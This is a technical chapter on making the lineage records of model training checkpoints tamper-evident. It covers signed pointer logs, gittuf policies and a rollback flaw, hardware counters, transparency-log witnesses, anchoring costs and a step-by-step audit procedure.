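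## Keeping a signed log of pointer changes

A signature on C4 covers the checkpoint's contents and ancestry, but not the claim that "main" should point to it. Whoever moves the pointer can vouch for that claim by signing a short log entry each time. Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed this defence for Git, and it suits checkpoints at least as well, because pointers move far less often in a training run than in a busy software project.

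Each entry contains a number n, the name of the pointer, the new commit and the hash of the previous entry. The entry's own name is the hash of those fields:

e_n = H( n, pointer, new commit, e_(n−1) )

As with the commits, the signature covers e_n but isn't part of it. For the example run, the latest entries look like this, with f₁ as the name of F1's commit:

```
entry   pointer   new commit   previous entry   signer
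  4     "main"    c4           e3               training service
  5     "main"    c5           e4               training service
  6     "main"    c6           e5               training service
  7     "chat"    f1           e6               fine-tuning team
```

A reader checks that the log still contains every entry they accepted before, recomputes the hashes of the new entries, and checks the signatures against a list of permitted keys. The last entry for "main" then shows which commit the pointer should contain.

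In a rollback, the pointer store returns c₄ while entry 6 names c₆, so the reader rejects c₄. The attacker could make the two agree by adding an entry that moves "main" back to c₄, but this needs a permitted key. Without one, the attacker has to hide entries 5 to 7. Anyone who has seen a later entry will notice the gap, including a customer who has only followed "chat", because e₇ fixes e₆ and e₆ names c₆. A new reader has nothing to compare the shortened log with, so they will accept it.

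Even a new reader can detect the substitution if they have the right public keys. The only entry that names F1 is for "chat", and changing that word to "main" invalidates both the hash and the signature. The log therefore protects readers better than remembering the last commit does, since a reader who last saw C4 would have accepted F1 as its descendant.

The log needs its own changeable pointer to the newest entry. But this pointer may only move to a log that contains the old log, which is a much simpler rule than the one for "main".

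The writer should update the log and the pointer in one atomic operation if the store allows it. Otherwise, it should write the log entry before moving the pointer. If it crashes between the two writes, the log is one entry ahead, and the restarted job can move the pointer to match. If the pointer moved first, a crash could leave a pointer change with no log entry, which looks like an attack.

### gittuf's log and its rules

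Researchers at New York University and the New Jersey Institute of Technology developed gittuf, which keeps such a log for Git repositories. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* (2025) announced the project's promotion to the foundation's middle tier. Yelgundhalli and colleagues report a trial of gittuf at Bloomberg, the financial data company.

gittuf calls its log the reference state log and stores it inside the repository. Every entry is a Git commit with no files. Its message contains the branch or tag, the new target and a number, and its parent link provides the hash of the previous entry. Any Git server can store this without modification, and every developer who uses gittuf gets a copy. On the other hand, the log inherits Git's weaknesses. It uses SHA-1 hashes in most repositories, and because each entry is a signed commit, Ginesin's method should also produce a twin of the newest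 entry.

A signed entry means little until the reader knows who may move which pointer. gittuf keeps these permissions in a policy with two parts. The root of trust lists the repository owners' keys and how many of them must sign a change to the root itself. Rule files then assign keys to branches, tags or folders. A policy for the example run might look like this:

```
root of trust   2 of {Ana, Ben, Cho}
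rule files      2 of {Ana, Ben, Cho}
"main"          1 of {training service}
"chat"          2 of {Dev, Eli, Fay}
```

Owners can also delegate, for example by letting the head of fine-tuning write further rules for "chat" without any power over "main". New readers have to get the first root keys from a trustworthy source or accept whatever keys they first download from the repository.

According to gittuf's design document, the policy contains only restrictions, so any key may move a pointer that no rule mentions. This default is dangerous for a lineage record because an operator who protects "main" but forgets "chat" leaves "chat" open to everyone who can write to the repository. A checkpoint store should refuse any pointer change that no rule allows.

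When a rule requires two people, one signs an approval and the other signs the log entry. The approval names the branch, its current commit and the file contents the branch should have after the change. Because the current commit is included, an old approval for moving "main" from C4 to C5 can't be replayed to move it from C6 back to C5. gittuf identifies the result by its files because a Git commit's hash depends on its creation time, which the approver can't know in advance. A checkpoint's commit exists before anyone moves the pointer, so the approval can name the commit itself, which also covers the checkpoint's training data and parent. The approval should also give the number of the expected log entry. Otherwise, the old approval could be reused if "main" legitimately returned to C4.

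### Verifying a change, and what it costs

To verify a branch, gittuf starts from the last entry the reader has already checked:

1. Find the policy and approvals in force at that entry.
2. Collect the later entries for the branch and for the policy, in order.
3. Skip any entry that a later annotation revokes.
4. If an entry changes the policy, check that enough of the old policy's root keys signed the new one, and apply the new one from then on.
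5. If an entry moves the branch, count the permitted keys that signed the entry or an approval, and compare the total with the threshold.
6. If rules protect particular files, check who changed each of them.

The gittuf log records policy changes and pointer moves in one order, which closes the gap that Guix leaves for revoked keys. A new entry signed with the stolen key fails because it comes after the entry that removed the key. Everything the engineer signed before the theft stays valid.

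Yelgundhalli and colleagues measured the overhead on the histories of two large projects, Git and Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. They created log entries for past changes to the main branches and, for Git, its release tags. The added data made the repositories 0.70 to 3.62 percent larger. Verifying 1,000 Kubernetes changes took 22 seconds with a rule for the main branch only, and 413 seconds with 30 more rules covering nearly 12,000 files. A checkpoint log doesn't need file rules, so at 22 milliseconds per change, an auditor could verify all 1,400 pointer moves of a long run in about half a minute.

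The team also examined seven past attacks on source code repositories and concluded that gittuf could have protected against all of them. This was an analysis on paper. Full protection also depends on every contributor using gittuf. If one developer pushes changes without it, the log has no entry for those changes until someone else adds one.

The version described in the May 2025 design document also fell short of the design because it didn't automatically verify new entries from the server. A person or a script had to start the check. On a training cluster, the program that loads checkpoints should run the verification itself and stop if the check fails.

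gittuf has no signed statement of freshness either. The Update Framework (TUF), a system for secure software updates that inspired gittuf's policy, has a server regularly sign and date a statement of the latest version. gittuf's developers left this out because a dated signature doesn't guarantee that readers receive the right log head. For an unattended release server it would still be worth having. If the training service signed the newest entry's hash every hour, an attacker with access only to the pointer store could hide C7 for an hour at most.

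### How an attacker could restore an old policy

In May 2026, gittuf's developers disclosed a flaw in its policy check (CVE-2026-44544). The flaw let anyone who could push to the log restore an earlier policy (GitHub, *gittuf's policy can be rolled back to prior valid versions*, 2026).

Suppose policy P1 allows an engineer named Dan to move "main". Someone steals Dan's key, and the owners publish P2, which removes the key. The thief, who can still push to the log, adds an entry that points the policy back to P1. gittuf then checks whether enough of P2's root keys signed P1. The check passes because Ana and Ben signed both policies. P1 takes effect again, and the thief can move "main" with Dan's key.

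The attack fails if the old policy lacks enough signatures from the current root keys. In the advisory's example, Alice and Bob signed the old policy, and the new one requires signatures from Alice and Carol. But removing an engineer usually changes the rules and not the root keys, so the attack could still succeed after the ordinary response to a stolen key.

Version 0.14.0 puts a number in every policy file and requires it to increase by one whenever the file changes. If P2 has number 2, P1 with number 1 can't follow it. After upgrading the software, an owner also has to run a command that adds the number to the existing policy. Everyone who verifies the repository has to upgrade too, because an old version would still accept P1. NVD's *CVE-2026-44544 Detail* lists a severity of 4.9 out of 10. That seems reasonable because the attacker needs push access, but hosting services always have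 that access, and they are among the attackers gittuf is meant to stop.

The log works as intended during such an attack. Nobody removes or reorders an entry, and anyone who lists the policy changes can see the false one. A hash chain fixes the order in which entries arrived, but a new entry can still refer to an old version. Policies, key lists and blocklists of faulty checkpoints all need a version number that only increases, and software that checks it. If the owners want the old rules back, they can publish them again as P3.

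### Returning to an earlier checkpoint on purpose

Training teams often have good reasons to go back. The loss may jump and not recover, or an engineer may discover that a faulty GPU has been producing wrong sums for hours. If the software simply resets the pointer, the log can't distinguish this from an attack. A deliberate return should therefore be a new entry with a reason:

```
entry 8
  pointer          "main"
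  new commit       c4
  kind             return
  replaces         c6
  reason           faulty GPU on machine 17 since step 4,310
  consequence      do not resume from or release C5 or C6
  approvers        Dev, Eli
  previous entry   e7
```

Training resumes from C4 and produces another checkpoint for step 5,000, C5b. Entry 9 moves "main" to C5b. A reader who has seen C6 can follow both moves automatically, because entry 8 has the required approvals. With Guix's check, someone would have to override a warning. The stated reason is only a claim, but an auditor can compare it with the hardware records and the logged loss.

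An auditor now has to distinguish the pointer's history from the checkpoint's lineage. "main" has pointed to C4, C5, C6, C4 and C5b in turn, but C5b descends only from C1 through C4. gittuf's recovery procedure revokes the bad entries and then creates a new commit with the old files, so that developers who already have the bad commit receive an update instead of assuming they are ahead. This is sensible for source code, but a new commit that contained C4's weights and named C6 as its parent would give those weights a false origin. It is better to point "main" back to C4 itself and record the reason in the log.

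Returning "main" to an earlier commit should also have a stricter rule than an ordinary save and require approval from two engineers. The training service needs to publish about every 14 minutes without waiting for a person, but its key should only be able to move "main" to a commit whose parent is the current one. gittuf's rules depend on the pointer's name and not on the direction of the move, so the operator would have to add this condition. A thief with the service's key could then still publish a forged successor, but couldn't return "main" to C4 or move it to F1.

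The garbage collector can also use the signed log as its list of protected commits, so C5 and C6 survive until somebody has checked whether the GPU was at fault.

### Sealing the state with a hardware counter

A storage provider can restore last week's copy of everything at once, including the pointer, the log and the reader's own record of what it last accepted. The software can detect this with a monotonic counter, a number in secure hardware that can only increase. It signs each new state together with the counter's next value, then advances the counter. If the counter reads 7 and storage returns a state signed with 5, the state is old.

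Earlier systems of this kind rejected every return to old data as an attack. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, present a system called REBOUND that allows authorised returns. A trusted program, which they call the reference monitor, runs in a protected area of the processor that the cloud provider can't read or alter. It maintains three Merkle trees to which it can only add: a catalogue V of all versions, a registry S of named snapshots and an audit log L. It combines their roots into one and seals the result with the counter value c:

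R = H( root of V, root of S, root of L )

seal = Sign( R, c )

Applied to the example, with the counter at 6 after the save of C6, a return to C4 would go as follows:

1. The monitor logs who asked for the return and why.
2. It checks the approvals and makes sure nobody has withdrawn C4.
3. It verifies against the current root R that C4 is in the catalogue.
4. It adds version 7, which has the same content hash as version 4 and a note that it came from there.
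5. It logs the completed operation and seals the new root with the value 7.
6. It saves the seal and advances the counter to 7.

The third step prevents an attacker from misleading the person making the decision. Suppose the operator has withdrawn C3 after finding a backdoor in it. An attacker who controls storage could show an engineer an old list of snapshots, with an old but genuine seal, on which C3 still appears as a safe choice. REBOUND checks every list against the newest root, where a permanent marker records C3's withdrawal. The flaw in gittuf's policy check made a similar attack possible, because the software accepted old but authentic information about what was allowed.

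An attacker who can cut the power at chosen moments might also try to get a half-finished operation accepted under the next counter value. After every crash, REBOUND raises the counter by two, which invalidates anything prepared for the skipped value.

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software releases, not model checkpoints. They ran build and release jobs for three programs ten times each. REBOUND added less than a second for the two small programs and about 10 seconds to a 220-second job for the database SQLite. Rollbacks took about 20 seconds, including less than a second for REBOUND. After 100 releases of 25 files each, an operation took 0.5 to 1 second per file. Nimble, an earlier system without authorised rollbacks, takes 30 to 40 milliseconds, and the team attributes much of the difference to the library it used for the Merkle trees.

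This overhead is acceptable for a training run as long as REBOUND registers only the commit. One second per save adds up to 23 minutes over 1,400 checkpoints, and the work can happen in the background. Registering all 26,700 chunks individually would take at least 3.7 hours per save. The run would add about 4,200 items to the three trees, compared with 2,700 in the team's tests, but the overhead grew slowly enough in those tests that the difference is unlikely to matter.

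Recent protected processors, including the AMD machines used in the tests, no longer have trusted counters, so the operator has to add a security chip, a hardware security module or a separate counter service. REBOUND also does not settle who may approve a rollback. An insider with the right permission can still roll back to a bad version or withdraw a good one, though not secretly. REBOUND suggests requiring two of three people to approve withdrawals but leaves this to future work. gittuf's thresholds would provide this kind of approval rule.

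### Write-once storage, separate accounts and split keys

Few operators will want to run their checkpoint store inside protected hardware. Three conventional measures make a signed log much harder to damage, and each protects against a different attacker.

Write-once storage prevents an object from being changed or deleted until a set date. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, Object Lock, even the account owner can't remove a locked object early without closing the account. Locking the log entries, commits and manifests costs little because they are small. Locking every chunk would commit the operator to paying for 157 TB, and would be a serious problem if a court ordered the operator to delete a model. The lock protects each stored version of an object but doesn't reserve its name, so someone with write access can still upload a different entry 6 under the same name. An ordinary request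 then returns the newer version, so readers should request the oldest version of each entry.

With separate administrative accounts, the people who manage the pointer store can't write to the log's storage, and the log's administrators can't move pointers. An attacker who steals one login then can't change both records to match, so tampering with either leaves a visible mismatch. In 2018 an attacker who took over one administrator's GitHub account locked out the developers of Gentoo, a version of Linux, and pushed malicious changes to its repositories. The separation fails if both accounts accept the same company login, because whoever administers that login controls both.

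Splitting signing authority among several keys limits the damage if any one is compromised. The training service's key must always be online, which makes it the easiest to steal, so it should be valid only for publishing the next checkpoint. Engineers use their keys to approve returns and releases. The root keys, which are used to change the policy, can stay offline in a safe. Requiring a threshold of signatures helps only if the keys are independent, and two engineers' keys amount to one if the same AI agent can operate both of their machines.

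| Measure | What it prevents or exposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log | Pointer moves without a permitted key | Hiding recent entries; misuse of a permitted key |
| Write-once storage | Deletion of old entries before the lock expires | False new entries; a server that conceals entries |
| Separate accounts | One login changing both pointer and log | Managers with authority over both |
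| Split keys | One person or thief approving a return or a new policy | Collusion; approval without checking |
| Monotonic counter | Storage that restores an old state | False information given to the monitor; a second device with its own counter |

For most training runs, the signed log, locked storage for its entries and a two-person rule for returns are probably the best value. The counter is worth the extra hardware mainly when the operator doesn't trust its cloud provider.

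### When the operator controls the log

gittuf's protection against split views comes from having many developers, each with their own key. If a server drops Alice's entry, Bob and Carol continue the log without it, and Alice sees that their version no longer matches hers. The server can't repair this, because it would have to sign Bob's and Carol's entries again on top of Alice's.

In the example run, a single service signs every entry for "main", and the operator holds that service's key and all the others. The operator can therefore show an auditor only the first four entries, or sign a different entry 5 after e₄ and continue a second log from there. Either version passes every check on hashes, signatures and approvals.

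The other measures don't prevent this, because the operator can put the second log in a new storage account with its own locks, or run a second copy of REBOUND with a fresh counter. Two different entries with the same number and valid signatures would be strong evidence of deceit, since only someone with the operator's key could have signed them, but somebody has to see both. A shortened log contains no contradiction, so an auditor can detect it only with a copy of a later entry's hash, such as e₇, kept where the operator can't change it.

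## Placing proof of the history outside the operator's control

An operator that holds every key can rewrite its own log, but it can't change a copy of a hash that someone else has already saved. Such a copy is called an anchor. If the auditor already has c₆ when the operator removes a forbidden dataset from C3, no recomputed chain will contain c₆, so the auditor can detect the change. The operator can still change the record openly and explain why.

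The newest entry of the signed pointer log, e₇, is a better anchor than c₆ because it also fixes where "main" and "chat" pointed over time. Either anchor is only 32 bytes, and the hard part is making sure everybody has the same 32 bytes.

### Tree heads and proofs

In a plain hash chain, someone who holds e₇ and wants to check entry 2 needs every entry in between. A transparency log avoids this by arranging its entries in a Merkle tree that only grows. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency (CT), a public record of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. According to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, its purpose is to let anyone audit both the authorities that issue certificates and the logs themselves.

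Whoever runs the log regularly signs a tree head, a short statement that contains the log's name, the number of entries and the Merkle root. (Log software often calls this a "checkpoint", which has nothing to do with saved models.) The seven entries of the example pointer log form this tree, where h1 is the hash of entry 1 and h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together:

```
                 R7
            /          \
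         R4              h567
       /    \           /    \
    h12      h34      h56     h7
    /  \     /  \     /  \
  h1   h2  h3   h4  h5   h6
```

An inclusion proof is the same kind of Merkle proof that an auditor uses to check a single chunk. For entry 6, it consists of h5, h7 and R4. The reader hashes entry 6, combines the result with h5 to get h56, then with h7 to get h567, then with R4 to get R7, and compares R7 with the signed tree head.

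A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged. An auditor who kept R4 from an earlier visit needs only h567 to check that hashing the two together gives R7. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the result would not match R7. The proof takes a few more hashes when the old size isn't a power of two.

An inclusion proof contains one 32-byte hash per level of the tree, so a log with a million entries, which has 20 levels, needs a proof of 640 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 AI agent actions, which matches the expected 14 hashes. The 1,400 pointer changes of a long training run would need 11 hashes, or 352 bytes. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could still rebuild the whole tree, and that preventing this would require secure hardware and a copy of the root held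 elsewhere.

### Why a log needs witnesses

A dishonest operator can maintain two trees. It signs R7 for the training cluster and a different root for the auditor, and each receives valid proofs from its own tree. The format specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing inconsistent tree heads, but no single reader can tell whether the operator complies.

To detect a split view, readers have to learn which tree heads other readers received, and *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) points out that this information must come from someone other than the untrusted server. Readers can exchange tree heads among themselves, which is called gossip. *Fortress* (2026) describes such outside channels as costly and sometimes unavailable, and investigates whether the social connections between users could replace them. That might work for a service with millions of users, but a training run with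 one auditor and three customers has hardly any such connections.

Witnesses are a better fit. A witness is an independent party that signs a tree head only after checking that the log has grown without changing older entries. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) introduced the idea, and the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* now specifies it in detail:

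1. The log sends the size of the last tree the witness signed, a new tree head, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and compares the old size with its own record.
3. It verifies the proof. If the size hasn't changed, the root must also be the same.
4. It saves the new tree head and returns a signature that includes the current time.

The witness keeps only the latest tree head of each log, and a proof contains at most 63 hashes, about 2 KB, so one small server can monitor many logs. The witness must compare and save tree heads in one atomic step, as pointer stores do with compare-and-swap, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise move its record backwards.

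According to a 2022 discussion on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source log project, a single witness signature shows only that this witness has seen no split view. A witness's first signature on a log shows even less, because the witness has no earlier tree head to compare with.

How many signatures readers need depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are N witnesses, readers require k signatures, and at most f witnesses would sign anything. Any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − N members. If

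2k − N > f

then at least one shared member is honest, and an honest witness won't sign two conflicting histories. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, two groups might share only one member, so a single dishonest witness makes a split view possible. A quorum of four raises the overlap to three and tolerates two dishonest witnesses. However, if two witnesses go offline, readers can't accept new tree heads until one returns.

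The 2015 design expects clients to demand at least f + 1 signatures. This ensures that at least one honest witness has seen each accepted tree head, but different honest witnesses could still see different histories and would have to compare records to expose the split. Unlike gossip, signatures work even on a training machine whose entire network connection an attacker controls, because readers can check them without contacting anyone.

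The time in each signature limits freezes just as an hourly statement from the training service does, but without relying on the operator's key. An honest witness that has signed the seven-entry tree won't later sign the four-entry tree with a new date, so readers only have to require recent signatures. The protocol doesn't specify how monitors, the people or programs that check a log for suspicious entries, should collect enough signatures to rule out an outdated view.

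Volunteers currently do much of the witnessing. IPng Networks, a network operator, runs several witnesses as a courtesy and plans to support one until December 2029, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. Google was still preparing its production witness in spring 2026, according to transparency.dev, a site for open-source log software. A model operator that expects questions in 2032 should save the signed tree heads and the witnesses' public keys with its commits. It should also choose witnesses with no stake in the result. For example, a witness run by Google would add little for a model trained by Google.

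### What a formal analysis of Certificate Transparency proved

Nobody has much experience with dishonest operators of model-lineage logs, so Certificate Transparency (CT) is the best available guide. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) models CT in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exists under given assumptions. The model assumes perfect cryptography and lets the attacker control the network and corrupt participants. When a browser accepts a false certificate and someone checks it, the evidence should identify everyone who caused the error and nobody else.

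For a training run, the operator plays the part of the certificate authority, a commit corresponds to a certificate, and the auditor acts as the monitor. These are the results when the monitor is honest:

| Version of CT | Honest log | Dishonest log |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CT | Identifies the authority at fault | The log can hide the false certificate, and nobody is identified |
| With gossip about tree heads | Identifies the authority at fault | Identifies the log, but can't settle whether the authority was at fault |
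| With auditing of the certificates browsers received | Identifies the authority at fault | Identifies both the authority and the log |

Plain Certificate Transparency (CT) moves trust from the certificate authority to the log. This helps when different organisations run the authority and the log, but an operator that logs its own commits runs both.

Gossip can expose a dishonest log without revealing the certificate it hid. The log's operator can prove to a browser that one tree contains a certificate, then show the monitor another tree without it. If the browser forwards its tree head, the monitor can prove that the operator maintained two trees. But the monitor still hasn't seen the certificate, so it can't tell whether the certificate was false or harmless. Under auditing, which Chrome uses, the browser sends the certificate itself.

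Customers who receive a model should send the auditor the full commit as well as the tree head and the proof. With only two conflicting tree heads, the auditor could show that the operator kept two histories, but not what the hidden one contained. An auditor could also ignore a finding, but Treitz shows that signed receipts for each submission make this detectable.

Chrome audits a random sample of certificates from users who have opted in. If it checks each certificate with probability p, the chance of catching at least one of n false certificates is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 5 percent, that chance is 92 percent for 50 false certificates but only 14 percent for three. Random checks therefore suit a browser with a very large number of users, but an operator with three customers should have the auditor check every release.

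Treitz models gossip and auditing but not witnesses, and so doesn't test the quorum rule above. But Treitz does calculate that all but one of the logs browsers trust must be honest, because browsers require promises from two of the seven or eight logs and an attacker can choose which two. Accepting any two of eight witnesses would have the same weakness.

### Five places for an anchor

| Anchor | Who must be trusted | Delay | Cost | What it reveals |
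|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rekor, a public log | The log, or enough witnesses; also somebody who monitors the entries | A few seconds | Free | The hash, signer and time, to everyone |
| Private log with outside witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Usually seconds | A small server and its upkeep | The log's name, size and growth, to the witnesses |
| Trusted timestamp | The timestamp authority | About a second | Little or nothing | A hash and a time, to the authority |
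| Blockchain entry | The chain's continued operation | Seconds to about a quarter of an hour | A fraction of a cent to several dollars | The hash, account and time, to everyone |
| Hash given to the auditor | The auditor | As long as a message takes | Practically nothing | Nothing in public |

Rekor, run by the Sigstore project, is the easiest to adopt because the standard model-signing software already supports it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job obtains a short-lived certificate, signs the model and records the signature in the log. The proof of inclusion is distributed with the model, so users can verify the signature after the certificate expires. Sigstore intends this to stop rogue insiders from releasing models in the company's name. But an insider who can use the company's signing identity can still sign a model, and someone at the company has to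 notice the unexpected log entry.

The same problem arises if a dishonest operator submits both the real c₆ and a forged one. Rekor accepts both, and each gets a valid inclusion proof, so the auditor has to look for every entry under the operator's identity. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* says version 2 no longer includes a search index, so the auditor needs monitoring software that reads the entire log. In a private log with numbered entries, there can be only one entry 6, and the witnesses will refuse a second version.

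Rekor's version 2 takes a few seconds to reply because it first adds the entry to the tree, and it then returns the inclusion proof. CT logs instead return a promise to add the certificate later, typically within 24 hours, which a dishonest log provider can break. Sigstore plans to replace the version 2 log periodically and freeze the old one, so operators should store their own copies of the proofs. Sigstore enabled witnessing in a November 2025 release. However, Sigstore's *rekor evolution* announces that the public service will keep version 1 as its default for the foreseeable future, partly to avoid disrupting users twice, since moving to quantum-resistant signatures will also require changes. Projects can still choose version 2, as NVIDIA does for its AICR software, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

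To obtain a trusted timestamp, the operator sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. This prevents anyone from backdating a commit, but an operator could still get two histories timestamped in March and decide in June which to show. A timestamp therefore works best alongside a log. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) uses both to protect records of AI agents' actions.

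*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* stores the Merkle roots of its training logs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured the cost of a similar design by writing 100 entries to a test network, each containing a root and a link to the previous entry. At the fees they assumed, an entry would cost $6.89 on Ethereum or about a quarter of a cent on a network that settles its transactions there.

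Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only the blockchain works between parties who haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. This is largely right, but a verifier still has to know which account belongs to the operator. An operator with two accounts could keep two histories, each properly anchored, and could do the same with two private logs under different names. To prevent this, the operator should name its account or log in its contracts and on its model cards before training starts.

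Giving the hash directly to the auditor is the simplest option and discloses nothing publicly. But this protects only that auditor, because the operator could give a different hash to a customer or a second auditor, who might never find out.

For most operators, the best arrangement is probably to turn the signed pointer log into a private transparency log, require signatures from four of five independent witnesses, and send every signed tree head to the auditor. Blockchain entries make more sense when the operator doesn't know who the other side in a future dispute will be. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and say that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have agreed on an auditor.

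### How much history stays open to rewriting

If the operator anchors every tenth commit, C10 and everything before it are fixed, but the operator can still rewrite C11 to C19 until it anchors C20.

With a time T between commits, an anchor after every kth commit and a delay d before the anchor takes effect, a commit stays exposed for at most

(k − 1) × T + d

For k = 10 and 14 minutes between commits, this is 126 minutes plus the delay. The blockchain prices above give a sense of what a shorter window costs over 1,400 commits:

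| Anchor after | Commits left open | Longest exposure, plus delay | Number of anchors | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit | None, once the anchor takes effect | Only the delay | 1,400 | $9,639 | $3.21 |
| Every 10th commit | Up to 9 | 2.1 hours | 140 | $964 | $0.32 |
| Every 100th commit | Up to 99 | 23.1 hours | 14 | $96 | $0.03 |

An operator using the cheaper network or a log has little reason to skip anchoring any commit. One that anchors less often should still anchor before every release and every important evaluation, since those are the checkpoints people will argue about.

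A short window mainly protects against later changes to the record, not against commits that were false from the start. An operator that learns of a lawsuit a week later is too late to alter the record unnoticed, and so is an attacker who steals the keys after the anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same limit in their system, which protects what the recorder wrote before a break-in but can't make what it writes afterwards trustworthy.

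The operator can also widen the window by postponing an anchor, so somebody outside has to know the schedule and ask about gaps. Some gaps will have innocent causes, such as log outages. Sigstore aims for 99.5 percent availability for its public log, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. During a run of 1,400 commits lasting about two weeks, that rate would mean about 1.6 hours of downtime, spanning seven commits. The training job can continue during an outage and anchor its newest commit when the service returns.

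### What an anchor gives away

Hashes of guessable values can expose people as well as training settings. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* tests a system called FG-Trac on medical datasets. FG-Trac replaces each user's identity with its SHA-256 hash, without a random salt. If the identities were eight-digit patient numbers, a laptop could hash all 100 million possibilities in under a minute and match the results to the log. FG-Trac publishes only the Merkle root, so this attack would require access to the log entries.

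The remedy is a salt, the random number already recommended for secret settings in a commit. A 32-byte salt makes guessing infeasible. The operator can't pick a different salt later to make another dataset fit, because that would require breaking the hash function. A separate salt for each field lets the operator reveal the dataset without revealing the learning rate. But if the operator loses a field's salt, it can no longer prove what the field contained.

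Bindschaedler and colleagues offer similar control over whole records by encrypting each record with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. Their system derives these keys from one key per batch, so a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch.

The timing of entries can be harder to hide than their contents. If a new entry appears every 14 minutes, a competitor can see when the run started, crashed, resumed and ended. Anyone who also knows the number of steps between commits can estimate how fast the cluster trains. In Rekor, an entry includes the signer's certificate, which may contain an employee's email address or the name of an internal project. A training job should therefore sign with a neutral service identity.

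An operator can hide the schedule by anchoring at fixed times, whether or not there is anything new. An hourly anchor leaves at most five commits exposed. Witnesses still see the size of the tree, but the operator can pad the log to five entries an hour with salted dummy entries, which it can later identify to the auditor. It has to continue this between runs, or witnesses will be able to tell from the hourly anchors when training starts and stops.

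### What no anchor can show

Witnesses check that a log grows correctly, not whether its entries are true. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* gives the example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness couldn't tell whether an entry describes legitimate firmware. Seyedkazemi Ardebili likewise states that whoever holds the signing key for an AI agent's records can sign a false one, and no later check will detect it.

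The largest gap is training that never enters the log. An operator could run a second job on another cluster, write no commits for it, and present a complete and properly witnessed history of the first job. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their system's goals because a recorder can't protect events that never reach it. They suggest that secure hardware could make the recorder harder to bypass, but leave this to future work.

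Customers can close part of the gap by refusing any model whose manifest doesn't appear in the log. Laurie and colleagues intended the same rule for certificates. They expected that browsers would eventually reject unlogged certificates, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. Under this rule, an operator that trained one model with a forbidden dataset and another without it could no longer log only the clean model and ship the other. It could still log the forbidden model with a false description of its data, or keep the model for internal use, where no customer would ask for a proof.

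## Auditing a lineage step by step

Suppose an outside auditor has to check the model that the operator released under "chat". This is F1, which the fine-tuning team trained from C4. The operator keeps a signed pointer log with seven entries, and independent witnesses sign its tree heads. The audit takes seven steps:

1. Get a recent tree head from someone other than the operator.
2. Check the log's signature and the witnesses' signatures on it.
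3. Replay the pointer log up to that head.
4. Follow the parent links from F1 back to the first commit.
5. Compare the steps and times in the commits with records of computer use.
6. Rehash the released checkpoint and a selection of the others.
7. Confirm that the weights in use match the approved commit.

A laptop can check the log and commits in minutes, even for a run with 1,400 commits. Comparing them with computer records takes far more human work, and rehashing requires moving far more data.

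There is little practical experience to draw on. The review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* covers 44 studies and finds that many propose architectures or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic production settings. Most of the times and costs below therefore come from arithmetic on the example run.

### Starting from a head the operator didn't choose

The auditor should write down a tree head before asking the operator for anything. It can come from a witness, a customer or the auditor's own files from an earlier visit, and it should be newer than the release of F1. The auditor should take the log's name from the contract or model card in which the operator announced it before training.

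The auditor then counts the valid witness signatures, using public keys obtained directly from the witnesses, and checks the signature dates. If the auditor kept R4 from an earlier visit, a consistency proof has to connect it to R7. Every head a customer has saved should pass the same test.

If nobody outside the operator has a saved head, the remaining steps can still find accidents and careless edits, but not a complete rewrite of the lineage. The auditor should state this limit in the audit report, then save the current head and send a copy to a second party to give the next audit a starting point.

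### Replaying the log and walking the parents

The operator hands over the log entries and the policy that lists who may move which pointer. The auditor recomputes the root, confirms that it equals R7, and checks each entry in order against the rules in force at that point. Every new commit on "main" should have the previous one as its parent, unless the entry records a deliberate return to an earlier commit with two approvals. Entry 7, which points "chat" to F1, needs signatures from two of Dev, Eli and Fay.

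To check the ancestry, the auditor's software starts from the released commit and works backwards:

```
to_check = [f1]
seen     = [f1]

while to_check is not empty:
    name   = remove one entry from to_check
    record = fetch the commit called name
    if there is no record:   report a missing parent, go to the next
    if H(record) != name:    report an altered commit, go to the next
    check the signature, run identity and step numbers
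    for each parent not in seen:
        add it to seen and to to_check
```

For F1, the program visits C4, C3, C2 and C1. For M1, the average of C6 and F1, it would follow both parents and visit each shared ancestor only once.

The contents of neighbouring commits also have to fit together. If C3 ends at step 3,000, C4 should start at step 3,001. A change in tokenizer or learning rate from one commit to the next needs an explanation. The data field has to match the dataset the operator claims to have used.

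The walk ends at a commit without a parent, which amounts to a claim that training started from random weights. An operator that started from another company's model could leave the parent field empty. The first logged loss values offer a rough check. An untrained model assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens its loss starts near ln(100,000), or about 11.5. A run whose loss starts at 3 almost certainly began with trained weights. But the operator also supplies the loss log and could falsify the first values.

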